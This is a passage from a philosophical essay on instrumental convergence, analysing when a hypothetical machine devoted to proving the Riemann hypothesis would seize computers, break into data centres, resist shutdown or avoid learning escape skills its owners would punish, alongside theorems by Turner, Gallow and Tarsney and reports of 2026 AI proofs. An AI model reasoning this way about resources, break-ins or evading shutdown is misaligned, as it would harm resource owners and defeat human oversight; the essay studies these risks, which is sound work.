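This calculation assumes that Sia treats her own choices as evidence about the prediction and that she can't commit herself in advance, although Gallow says he could make the same points with a different decision theory. What a machine knows doesn't affect the facts about prime numbers, but it might affect what the machine's owners do. If they would shut down a machine that had learned how to escape, it could have a reason not to learn how.

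Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* takes the same step from ends to means in epistemology. It defends the Zetetic Instrumental Principle, according to which anyone who wants to settle a question ought to take the necessary means to settling it. This principle would require the Riemann machine to obtain electricity and to keep working until it has an answer. It would require the machine to take over the Solar System only if no smaller computer could settle the hypothesis. The argument that the machine would also seek resources that are merely helpful assumes that it maximises its chance of success. Friedman's principle also concerns what an inquirer ought to do, whereas the argument about the machine is meant to predict what it will do.

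### Where the premises can fail

The agent may not need to do the computing itself. Bostrom allows that an agent with reliable expert advice might have little use for its own intelligence or knowledge. An agent that wanted to know the height of a mountain, for example, could look it up. But nobody can tell the Riemann machine the answer, and by definition no human mathematician reasons as well as a superintelligence. Even if the machine's best plan were to lend its computers to someone else, it would want that person to have more computers.

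Bostrom expects agents to look for more efficient algorithms, which do more on the same hardware and so might reduce the need for matter. If a better algorithm lets the machine find the proof with the computers it already has, the machine has no use for more. But if the problem is still too large, the algorithm makes each additional computer more useful.

The machine might also use time in place of more hardware, because the single-question utility function has no deadline. It could run a 100-year search on the computers it already has. But if there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the machine is permanently destroyed, its chance of completing the search is about 37 per cent. With ten times as many computers, and a search that divides neatly among them, it would need only ten years and have about a 90 per cent chance of finishing. It would have about the same chance if it kept its present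 computers and reduced the annual risk to 0.1 per cent. Resources and security can therefore substitute for each other, and a machine that can't get one has more reason to seek the other.

More resources don't help with every goal. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving her mind or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Some mathematical questions are similar, since any laptop can instantly check whether 1,001 is prime. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly harder, but we can't infer from its difficulty how much more computing power would help.

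According to *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. This is fairly easy to give for the Riemann machine. One action promotes its goal better than another if it makes the machine more likely to settle the hypothesis. It is harder for a machine whose goal is to learn as much as possible, because the designers first have to decide how much each piece of knowledge is worth.

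The premise that people find least like themselves is that nothing else weighs against taking resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The Riemann machine has no such concerns, because the thought experiment excludes them. Thorstad's objection is more about whether anyone would build such an agent.

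He thinks modern language models make it less likely, because people can give them tasks in ordinary language and the models have a lot of information about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, which he called "far from the best model", to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, as Russell had imagined a badly instructed system doing. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model could recognise the problem, but weak evidence of how an agent would act if it could carry out the plan. The refusal also fits Yudkowsky's distinction between a machine that does mathematics because someone asked it to and one whose only goal is to do mathematics.

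How hard it is to acquire resources depends heavily on the agent's situation. Bostrom accepts that an agent without advanced technology may find expansion too difficult to be worthwhile, and that an agent that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach. He also thinks the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. His case for unlimited expansion applies to an agent that has no serious rivals and can build self-copying spacecraft. After building and launching one successful probe, it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, so even a small benefit could justify the effort.

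An impatient agent, which values resources less the later it receives them, might still keep expanding. Bostrom points out that it would also care less about the resources spent on a probe it won't launch for another 100 million years. That delay discounts the spending and the gain by the same factor, so the later launch can still be worthwhile.

Gallow warns against assuming that costs will be low for a superintelligence. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know an agent's costs without knowing its desires. This warning is reasonable when an agent's goals are unknown, but costs are easier to estimate when the goal is known. Suppose a machine that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible pauses for a year to build hardware that doubles its speed. It makes up the lost digits in the following year and is ahead from then on. Gallow suggests that an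 agent might prefer not to take time away from its calculations. An agent that wanted to be calculating at every moment would refuse to pause, but that is a different goal from wanting to compute the most digits.

### Useful, pursued and pursued to catastrophe

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many agents would pursue certain things because those things would help most agents. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. The fifth premise of the argument above is meant to fill this gap, and the break-in example shows how much it matters. The data centre would be useful to the machine whatever the odds, but if the machine had a 70 per cent chance of getting away with the break-in and would be shut down permanently if it failed, it should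 leave the data centre alone.

Thorstad adds a third claim, that many agents would pursue such things far enough that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He points out that most people want some money and influence, but very few want to control the world. Showing that an agent would seek more resources doesn't show that it would seek enough to cause a catastrophe.

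The Riemann machine would have reason to seize more resources only if they remained useful on a very large scale and taking them were safer for the machine than stopping earlier. If rented computers could raise its chance of finding an answer from 60 to 69 per cent, an attack that offered 70 per cent would add only one percentage point. If failure meant permanent shutdown, the attack would have to be more than about 98.6 per cent likely to work to be worthwhile. If nobody could effectively oppose the machine, the one-point gain could be enough reason to attack.

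Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. He expects conflict when agents want different things and won't give way. Like power over the pizza order, knowledge of a proof can be shared by any number of people, but two users can't use the same atoms for different purposes, so the conflict in the Riemann story is over the computers.

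### Theorems about agents with unknown goals

Several researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues (2021). As Thorstad explains, their model has a finite number of states. At each step, the agent moves to a state and receives a reward that depends on that state, with later rewards counting for less. A state's power is roughly the reward the agent could expect to collect from there if it acted as well as possible, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

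Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any set of rewards and considering all the ways of swapping them among the states. Suppose one state gives access to all the futures that another does, apart from differences in labelling, and possibly to more. They prove that the first state then has at least as much power as the second under most of these swaps. Under certain conditions, moving towards the larger range of futures is also more often the best choice. They model shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so under most reward functions, the best choice is to avoid it.

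For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or go through a door to nine rooms, and can stay in any of them forever. Only one of these ten options gives a reward. If nobody knows which, going through the door is the best choice in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do. Thorstad also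 objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on swapped versions of them.

These are strong objections to predicting the behaviour of an unknown agent by counting reward functions. They mostly don't apply to the Riemann machine, because its goal is known. It would stay out of Dreamland, however large, because it could never find a proof there. For the same reason, it would avoid being shut down before it had an answer.

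Gallow reaches a much more sceptical result by drawing Sia's desires at random. He assumes that her desire for each possible world has the same expected strength, is as likely to fall a given amount above that expected value as below it, and is independent of her desires for other worlds. He then proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, her desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. This holds even if one action is to acquire resources and the other is to do nothing.

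When an agent has three or more actions to choose from, Gallow finds a slight bias towards those that leave less to chance. In his illustration, the probabilities of choosing each of three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards actions that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. The bias towards later choices is itself uncertain in a particular case. Gallow wrote in a comment on a draft that more plans begin by keeping choices open, but their results are also harder to predict, and he couldn't say which effect would be stronger.

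Intellectual goals don't fit the assumption that an agent's desires about different worlds are unrelated. If the Riemann machine is fully satisfied by finding a proof on a Tuesday, it will be just as satisfied by finding it on a Wednesday in an otherwise identical world. Its desires follow a simple pattern, and many plans for getting more computers lead to worlds that match that pattern. Gallow's results show that instrumental rationality alone doesn't make an agent with random desires seek resources, but they don't show that an agent with an intellectual goal would be indifferent to them.

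Tarsney defends a more moderate position. His agents maximise expected utility in a decision tree with finitely many choices and outcomes. He also draws their utility functions at random, but assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about.

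Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers every lottery another does and at least one more. This covers Good's theorem, since an agent given free information can always ignore it. With a little idealisation, it also covers survival, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. For the Riemann machine, the additional lotteries matter only if at least one gives it a better chance of settling the hypothesis than it already had.

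Tarsney gets a stronger result when an option extends an agent's range of lotteries in every direction. Any agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally will then choose that option, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. The Riemann machine is such an agent, because it prefers outcomes with an answer to those without one. He suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, but says this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

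He also considers options that offer a wider range of lotteries over different outcomes. If one option's range contains a relabelled version of the other's, with room to spare on every side, a random agent is still more likely to choose that option, though no longer certain to. But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

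A machine looking for a very difficult proof is more like an agent that wants only one outcome. It would rather have the power to make that outcome more likely than the power to prevent one disaster among many. So even if it has some reason to seek more power in general, the resources it seeks depend on its goal and how close it is to achieving it.

Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many similarly powerful agents, he expects that pursuing power would be risky and would mean giving up other things an agent might want. A Riemann machine in that world might do best to trade its partial results for computer time.

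## How much extra computing power is worth to a mathematical question

Before a machine trades for computers, steals them or waits for better ones, it has to estimate how much they would help it reach its goal. The benefit varies enormously between intellectual goals. With ten times as much computing power, a machine that calculates pi could produce more than eight times as many digits, but a machine that looks for a proof by trying every possible string of symbols might be unable to search strings even one symbol longer.

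The thought experiment can now be compared with a real case, because the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. The thought experiment still makes sense, because the Riemann machine starts work before anyone has an answer.

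### Digits of pi

StorageReview, a technology news site, holds the record for calculating pi, with 314 trillion digits. According to ScienceAlert, a single server did the whole calculation in roughly 110 days. TechRadar reports that the server drew about 1,600 watts and used about 4,305 kilowatt-hours, which is 13.7 kilowatt-hours per trillion digits. At its peak the calculation filled 1.43 pebibytes of disk space, or about five bytes per digit.

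With the usual methods, the work needed for *n* digits grows roughly in proportion to

*n* · (log *n*)³

The logarithm changes slowly, so going from 314 to 628 trillion digits takes about 2.13 times as much work. Storage has to grow too, and it has often been the tighter limit. During the 31.4-trillion-digit calculation of 2019, the processors ran at only 12 per cent of capacity because the disks couldn't keep up, according to *Google Cloud Topples the Pi Record*, on the website of the program used for the recent records.

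Better engineering can replace a lot of hardware. The previous record, of 300 trillion digits, took 225 days. About 50 of those days were downtime, mostly from problems such as power cuts and unreliable air conditioning, according to *News (2025)* on the same website. TechRadar reports that the run used over 33,000 kilowatt-hours, so StorageReview computed slightly more digits with about an eighth of the energy. An agent with the endless-computation goal would want such savings, but it would use them to compute more digits.

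### Trying every possible proof

A formal proof is a string of symbols that a computer can check. The crudest way to find one is to generate every string, shortest first, and test each of them. If there are *b* options at every step, there are *b*^*L* candidates of length *L*. A machine that can test *N* candidates therefore reaches a length of about

*L* = log *N* / log *b*

If an exhaustive search with *b* options at each step can reach *L* steps, *k* times as much computing power lets it reach *L* + log *k* / log *b* steps. With two options at each step, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about ten steps.

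The Sun gives an idea of the limits. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much. If a machine with all of those data centres captured the Sun's entire output and ran equally efficient computers on it, it could extend its search by

log₂(7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 53

binary choices. In an alphabet of 64 symbols, each symbol takes six binary choices, so the Sun would add fewer than nine symbols to the length of the proofs it could find. The same increase in power would give a machine calculating pi about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ times as many digits, provided that it could also build the storage.

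More efficient computers wouldn't greatly increase the length of the proofs a search could reach. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a machine could test a whole proof with that much energy and had all the energy the Sun will give off in the next five billion years, it would reach proofs of about 214 binary choices, or 36 symbols. Colder computers would need less energy, and computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid the limit, but every further thousandfold gain would add only about ten choices.

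Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines. Even if each of those lines involved only one binary choice, an exhaustive search would face 2^76,000 candidates, and the extra computing power from the Sun would reduce that only to the equivalent of 2^75,947. Someone may find a much shorter proof, but there is no reason to expect one of 36 symbols. A Riemann machine that could only search blindly would have gained almost nothing by dismantling the Solar System.

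### What a good idea is worth

Mathematicians don't look for proofs by trying every candidate, and a superintelligence wouldn't either. Suppose a proof takes 60 binary choices, which gives about 10¹⁸ candidates. If the machine guesses a useful intermediate result halfway along, it can run two searches of 30 choices each, with about two billion candidates in total. That guess speeds up the search as much as having over 500 million times as many computers would.

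Good judgement can also increase the value of additional hardware. If the machine spots promising steps so well that it needs to consider only 1.1 options per step on average, 53 doublings of its computing power take it about 385 steps further instead of 53. It might also use the hardware to improve its own judgement, which could increase the returns further.

Insight-led search can also get less from extra computers than the formula suggests. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If a machine's way of thinking keeps it away from the right area, a million copies that think the same way will all miss it. Some work also has to be done in sequence. If a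 tenth of the work must, no number of computers running in parallel can finish more than ten times faster than one. If the computers formed a ring around the Sun at the Earth's distance, a useful result could also take over 16 minutes to get from one side to the other.

If a machine's only goal is to answer one question, the value of extra computing power is the increase in the probability of finding an answer. Let *D* be the number of times the machine would have to double its present computing power to find one. After *d* doublings, its chance of success is P(*D* ≤ *d*). If it knows only that a blind search would need up to 100,000 more binary choices, with every number up to that limit equally likely, then the Sun's 53 doublings add about 0.05 percentage points. But if it expects its ideas to improve with computing power, and assigns each of the next 53 doublings a 1 per cent chance of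 being the one that succeeds, the Sun adds 53 percentage points. Logarithmic returns can therefore be large enough to make the Sun very attractive.

In this second case, later gains require far more energy than earlier ones. Doubling the world's data centres adds one percentage point, and so does going from half of the Sun's output to all of it. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be enough for only the first 21 or 22 doublings. A machine that had to pay for its energy would stop long before it had the whole Sun, but it could do great damage on Earth first.

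### What a calculation can and can't settle

For some questions, even unlimited computing power is no use unless the machine finds the right kind of argument. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis* (2002) that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the numbers that divide *n*, including *n* itself, and let *H*ₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards,

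σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + e^*H*ₙ · ln *H*ₙ

For example, the divisors of 12 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32.

If the hypothesis had been false, a machine that tested 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually have found a number that broke this rule, though nobody could have said in advance how long that would take. Since the hypothesis is true, the machine would have gone on testing forever without proving it.

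Checking the zeros of the zeta function has the same limitation. In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²* (2021), Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian verified that all of the approximately 12 trillion zeros with an imaginary part greater than 0 and at most 3 × 10¹² have a real part of exactly 1/2. A larger computer could check more, but it would always leave infinitely many unchecked.

Long runs of favourable cases have misled people about prime numbers before. Datta mentions that there are 78,498 primes below a million, whereas Gauss's method gives an estimate of about 78,627. The estimate has been too high in every full count so far. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often, and mathematicians expect this to happen first near 10³¹⁶. A machine whose goal was accuracy might still value each additional check, because the check could raise its confidence a little,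 but a machine whose goal was a proof would have little use for more checks.

A proof covers every case at once. A computer can list every proof that follows from a given set of axioms, so it will eventually find a proof or a refutation of a statement if the axioms allow either. If they allow neither, the statement is independent of them and the search never ends. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements undecided. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can determine in advance which searches will end. A machine that had searched for a million years without success couldn't conclude from this alone that it should stop.

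If the Riemann hypothesis were false, Lagarias's test would refute it by ordinary arithmetic, so it couldn't be independent of any axioms that include ordinary arithmetic. A proof that it was independent of such axioms would therefore show that it was true. The machine could settle the question this way, but it would need stronger axioms to make the argument.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems in Alpöge's proof rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is therefore not independent of those axioms, though weaker ones might not settle it. A machine that started work before the proof would not have known this. If it thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the axioms it accepted couldn't settle the hypothesis, no amount of computing power could have raised its chance of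 finding a proof or refutation from them above 95 per cent.

### What it took to find answers in 2026

AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026, with very different amounts of computing power. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports a stated computing cost of about $2,000 for all ten, or $200 each.

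A month later OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the flow can break down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes a project that used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. If the project cost $2 million, it cost ten thousand times as much as one of the August results, or about 13 doublings.

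The money seems mainly to have sped up the work. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its agents found the answer about 88 hours after the first one started. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on the problem with publicly available models and made their breakthrough in mid-August. They had solved three closely related problems, but not the full one. OpenAI started after hearing rumours of their work and used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was pursuing. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and, by his account, got no answer. It is therefore hard to tell how much the extra computing power contributed to the result.

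The same OpenAI project also covered the other Millennium problems then open, including the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI announced no proof of that hypothesis. Anthropic had also asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude did not find a proof, but Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a related result that nobody had requested.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large batch of results, 706 by Understanding AI's count, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros at issue all have a real part between 0 and 1. Mathematicians already knew of a region near 1 that contains none, but it narrows as the imaginary part grows. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that a strip of fixed width next to 1 contains no zeros. The full hypothesis says that this strip extends from 1/2 to 1, the greatest width possible. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan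 Keating of Oxford calls the quasi-Riemann result a colossal shock, but says that its proof uses many ideas people had already toyed with.

Alpöge began working on the full hypothesis in earnest that same day. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he and Claude tried several approaches, made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November and had a proof of a more general version a day later. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two quite different ideas from a simplified problem and found the right setting for them. Claude then worked out much of the rest, and "far outpaced" him near the end. This looks much more like the halfway idea above than an exhaustive search. It doesn't show how much computing power a different team would have needed, and Claude could draw on 167 years of other people's mathematics.

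According to unwire.hk, the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the proof. These are good reasons for the institute to wait, but they cast little doubt on the result, since several independent programs have checked it.

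The proof required far less computing power than a Solar System full of computers would provide, but very few people could have known that in advance. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that only a month earlier Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date. A superintelligence might estimate the difficulty of a problem much better than they did. If it couldn't, it would have to plan for the problem being far harder than it turned out to be, and a large reserve of computers looks most useful in that case.

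### Small gains, falling costs and delay

Bostrom's argument could hold even if extra resources brought only small gains, because self-copying probes would make resources in space so easy to acquire. He gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use the rest of the cosmos to calculate better ways of using that planet and to build stronger defences around it. He thinks this could continue indefinitely despite steeply falling returns, because acquiring more resources would also keep getting easier.

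The returns to a blind search would fall very steeply. If a machine expands in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it controls grows roughly as the cube of time, and the total computing it has done grows roughly as the fourth power. Expanding for ten times as long therefore gives it 10,000 times as much computing, which lets the search cover only about 13 more binary choices. This estimate ignores the time results take to travel home, and the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually end the process. The machine would carry on for 13 more choices only if it had to give up almost nothing it valued.

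Bostrom lists reasons why even an agent without rivals might not develop a technology. The likely benefit may not justify the resources required, or the agent may have no use for the technology. An agent that isn't sure it will remain stable may also avoid technologies that would make a breakdown more likely or more harmful. For a Riemann machine, one such risk might be that distant copies of itself drift towards other goals and return to take its computers.

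The agent also has to decide whether to expand before working on the problem. Suppose that in five years it could build a thousand times as much computing power as it has now, but the construction would occupy all its present computers, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something destroys it. If the search divides neatly among the computers, the agent's chances of solving the problem depend on how much work is left.

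| Work left, in years on its present computers | Chance of success if it starts at once | Chance if it expands first | Largest extra risk worth taking to expand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95.1% | 95.1% | None |
| 6 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.0% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | Almost any |

The last column gives the highest one-off risk of destruction, on top of the annual 1 per cent, that the machine should accept to expand. With five years of work left, it would do slightly better to start the work at once than to expand first. With 100 years left, it should try to expand even if the attempt is more likely than not to destroy it.

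With a million years of work left, expansion adds only 0.004 percentage points to the machine's chance of solving the problem. The machine should still take almost any risk to expand, because it has practically no chance otherwise and, by definition, nothing else to lose. A person with such poor prospects would probably give up on the problem and do something else.

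## Whether an answered question ends the search for resources

A machine whose goal is to answer a single question should risk almost anything to expand, but only until it has the answer. Once the Riemann machine has a proof, it seems to have no reason to acquire another computer or even to stay switched on. If that is right, such a machine would be much safer than one that calculates pi, at least after it succeeds.

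People who make this reply often say that the machine's goal is limited, which can mean several things. The goal can be bounded in value, satiable, or time-limited. A time-limited goal counts only what happens before a certain date. Satisficing is a way of choosing, in which a satisficer accepts any option it judges good enough instead of looking for the best one.

An agent can have any of these properties without the others. The goal of computing as many digits of pi as possible by midnight is time-limited, but it is neither bounded nor satiable, and a machine with that goal could use any number of computers before midnight. The machine is a satisficer if it would accept any plan that it expects to produce a trillion digits, even though more digits would still serve its goal better. The Riemann machine's goal is bounded and satiable but has no deadline, and the machine isn't a satisficer.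 It would choose a plan with a 99.9999 per cent chance of success over one with a 99.9998 per cent chance, regardless of how that plan would affect anyone else.

### Knowledge as a stopping point

The philosophical case for stopping is that knowledge satisfies curiosity as nourishment satisfies hunger. In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) argues that curiosity is a desire directed at a question, and that only knowing the answer satisfies it. Merely seeming to know isn't enough, just as a pill that makes people feel nourished doesn't feed them. Whitcomb admits that he sometimes checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, although he knows well before the fifth check that it works. He thinks this goes wrong in the same way as eating after one has had enough.

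Being almost certain isn't sufficient either. Before she hears the result, someone who holds a losing ticket in a billion-ticket lottery can be 99.9999999 per cent confident that it won't win. Whitcomb thinks it would be improper for her to close the question by believing this, however long the odds, because she doesn't know it. A machine with a carefully checked proof might be exactly as confident, yet most people would say that the machine knows its answer and she doesn't. A designer therefore can't define Whitcomb's stopping point as a level of confidence, which makes it hard to write into a utility function.

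Whitcomb also holds that whether someone should reopen a question can depend on facts that she can't discover by reflection. He compares her to a driver who misreads a 45 speed limit sign as 55 because of an optical illusion. The driver ought to slow down but has no way of knowing that she should. In the same way, a machine may have achieved its goal completely and still assign a small probability to having failed. A satiable goal has a stopping point, but the agent may never be certain that it has reached it.

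### Thirty-two paperclips and one proof

Bostrom builds his answer on this residual doubt. After making its 32 paperclips, his paperclip agent could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that all meet the specifications, and to correct any mistakes. It could then keep repeating the tests. Each batch would be less useful than the last, but the agent would continue testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

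The same reasoning applies to a proof. Suppose that a program has checked the Riemann machine's proof line by line, and that the remaining chance of an error is one in a billion. There might be a bug in the program, a fault in the hardware, or a mistake in how the machine translated the hypothesis into formal language. Each further check has a 50 per cent chance of catching an error if there is one, and the machine can repair any error it catches. The *k*-th further check then raises the chance that the machine ends up with a correct proof by about

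10⁻⁹ / 2^*k*

The first check is worth half a billionth, the second a quarter of a billionth, and so on. If each check also reduces utility by *c*, the machine runs another one only if the next gain is greater than *c*.

| Cost of each check, *c* | Further checks the machine runs | Remaining chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 9 | 1 in 512 billion |
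| 10⁻¹⁵ | 19 | 1 in 524 trillion |
| 0 | No limit | Falls towards zero |

Dividing *c* by a thousand adds only about ten checks, so the machine soon stops even when *c* is tiny. It carries on forever only if *c* is exactly zero. Even then, the infinitely many checks are together worth only a billionth as much as settling the hypothesis. A person would ignore such a small gain because they care about other things, but the Riemann machine has no other goal to weigh against it. If it valued leaving people unharmed even a millionth as much as settling the hypothesis, that concern would outweigh all the remaining checks by a thousand to one.

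The calculation also assumes that the machine can repair any error it finds. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of repairing an error, each check would be worth a tenth as much, and if it had no chance, it would have no reason to check.

Checking an answer endlessly doesn't necessarily require unlimited hardware. Suppose the machine can run one check a day on its present computers, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that something destroys it. The only benefit of running all the checks at once would be avoiding the risk of destruction while it works through them, a benefit worth about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Now suppose it could break into a data centre that would run them all immediately, but its owners would shut the machine down permanently if they caught it. It should break in only if the attempt is more than about 99.99 per cent likely to work.

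Remaining doubt is most dangerous when the machine's own computers can't run any more useful checks, because the machine then has much less reason for caution. It already has the proof, so it would lose nothing by being shut down, and any chance that the break-in would succeed would be a reason to try.

### Whether someone who knows should check again

In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) asks whether endless checking can be wrong for any reason besides the wasted time. Her example is a person who leaves for work and keeps worrying about the stove. He looks at the dial, feels the burner, calls a neighbour and then calls a friend in case the neighbour is unreliable. Each check gives him better evidence, and by Good's theorem, free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Friedman still thinks he eventually makes a mistake.

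Friedman accepts that one more check can be reasonable even for someone who knows the answer. For example, patients would want their doctors to look at the chart again before amputating an arm. But on her view, anyone who is genuinely checking suspends judgement while doing so, and at some point the evidence becomes too good to justify that. Someone who has just left the sofa where she was chatting with Joe can't reasonably be agnostic about whether Joe is at the party. Beyond that point, Friedman says, there is a serious objection to checking again, even if the checker knows that more evidence is available. She doesn't give a maximum number of checks and allows that the limit may depend on the stakes.

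Woodard (2022) argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can check an answer without suspending judgement about it. A student who solves an equation and gets *x* = 15 can know that this is right and still substitute 15 back into the equation to become more confident. Biologists who know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain dense bodies can look again with an electron microscope, which would expose different errors. People may also check in order to be certain, to know that they know, or to make a belief less vulnerable to misleading evidence later. Woodard thinks it is natural, but not required, to stop inquiring once one knows the answer.

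In *Inquiring and Making Sure*, Haziza agrees that people can rationally inquire into what they already know, but he thinks they are still aiming at knowledge. They are making sure they have it, and he thinks it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. This closely describes Bostrom's paperclip agent. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, also defends double-checking, because an inquirer may have good reason to set aside something she knows. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* goes further, arguing that someone who has worked out that a bill comes to $45, and then gets evidence that her reasoning may be faulty, ought to check the sum.

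Woodard argues convincingly that someone who knows an answer can still have reason to check it, but such reasons can become too weak to justify the effort. Friedman's objection would stop the Riemann machine only if the machine cared about suspending judgement without justification. It doesn't, and it can run another test without suspending judgement at all, while remaining 99.9999999 per cent confident in its proof. Whether the machine stops depends on the resources a check would use, which Friedman deliberately leaves out of her argument.

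Friedman suspects that repeating the same test soon stops improving the checker's evidence. If the machine mistranslated the hypothesis, a thousand runs of the same program will confirm the same wrong statement. To keep halving its doubt, it would need tests that fail in different ways, as the two types of microscope do. It might therefore have more use for different hardware, newly written programs or other mathematicians than for more identical computers.

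### The danger comes before the answer

A satiable goal limits what a machine has reason to do after it succeeds. Before then, a goal with a maximum value of 1 can justify any effort that makes an answer more likely. In the earlier example, each of the next 53 doublings of the machine's computing power had a 1 per cent chance of producing the answer. Each doubling is worth ten million times as much as all the checks the machine could ever run on a finished proof. If the machine's axioms can't settle the question, it never satisfies its goal.

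An upper limit on utility does rule out one type of recklessness. A machine that values every digit of pi equally would give up a certain trillion digits for a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁹ digits, because the gamble gives it ten times as many on average. With a suitable upper limit, it would keep the trillion. But the Riemann machine has no larger prize to gamble for, since no outcome is better for it than having an answer. It has reason to take the Sun simply because doing so raises its chance of success, and the upper limit doesn't change that.

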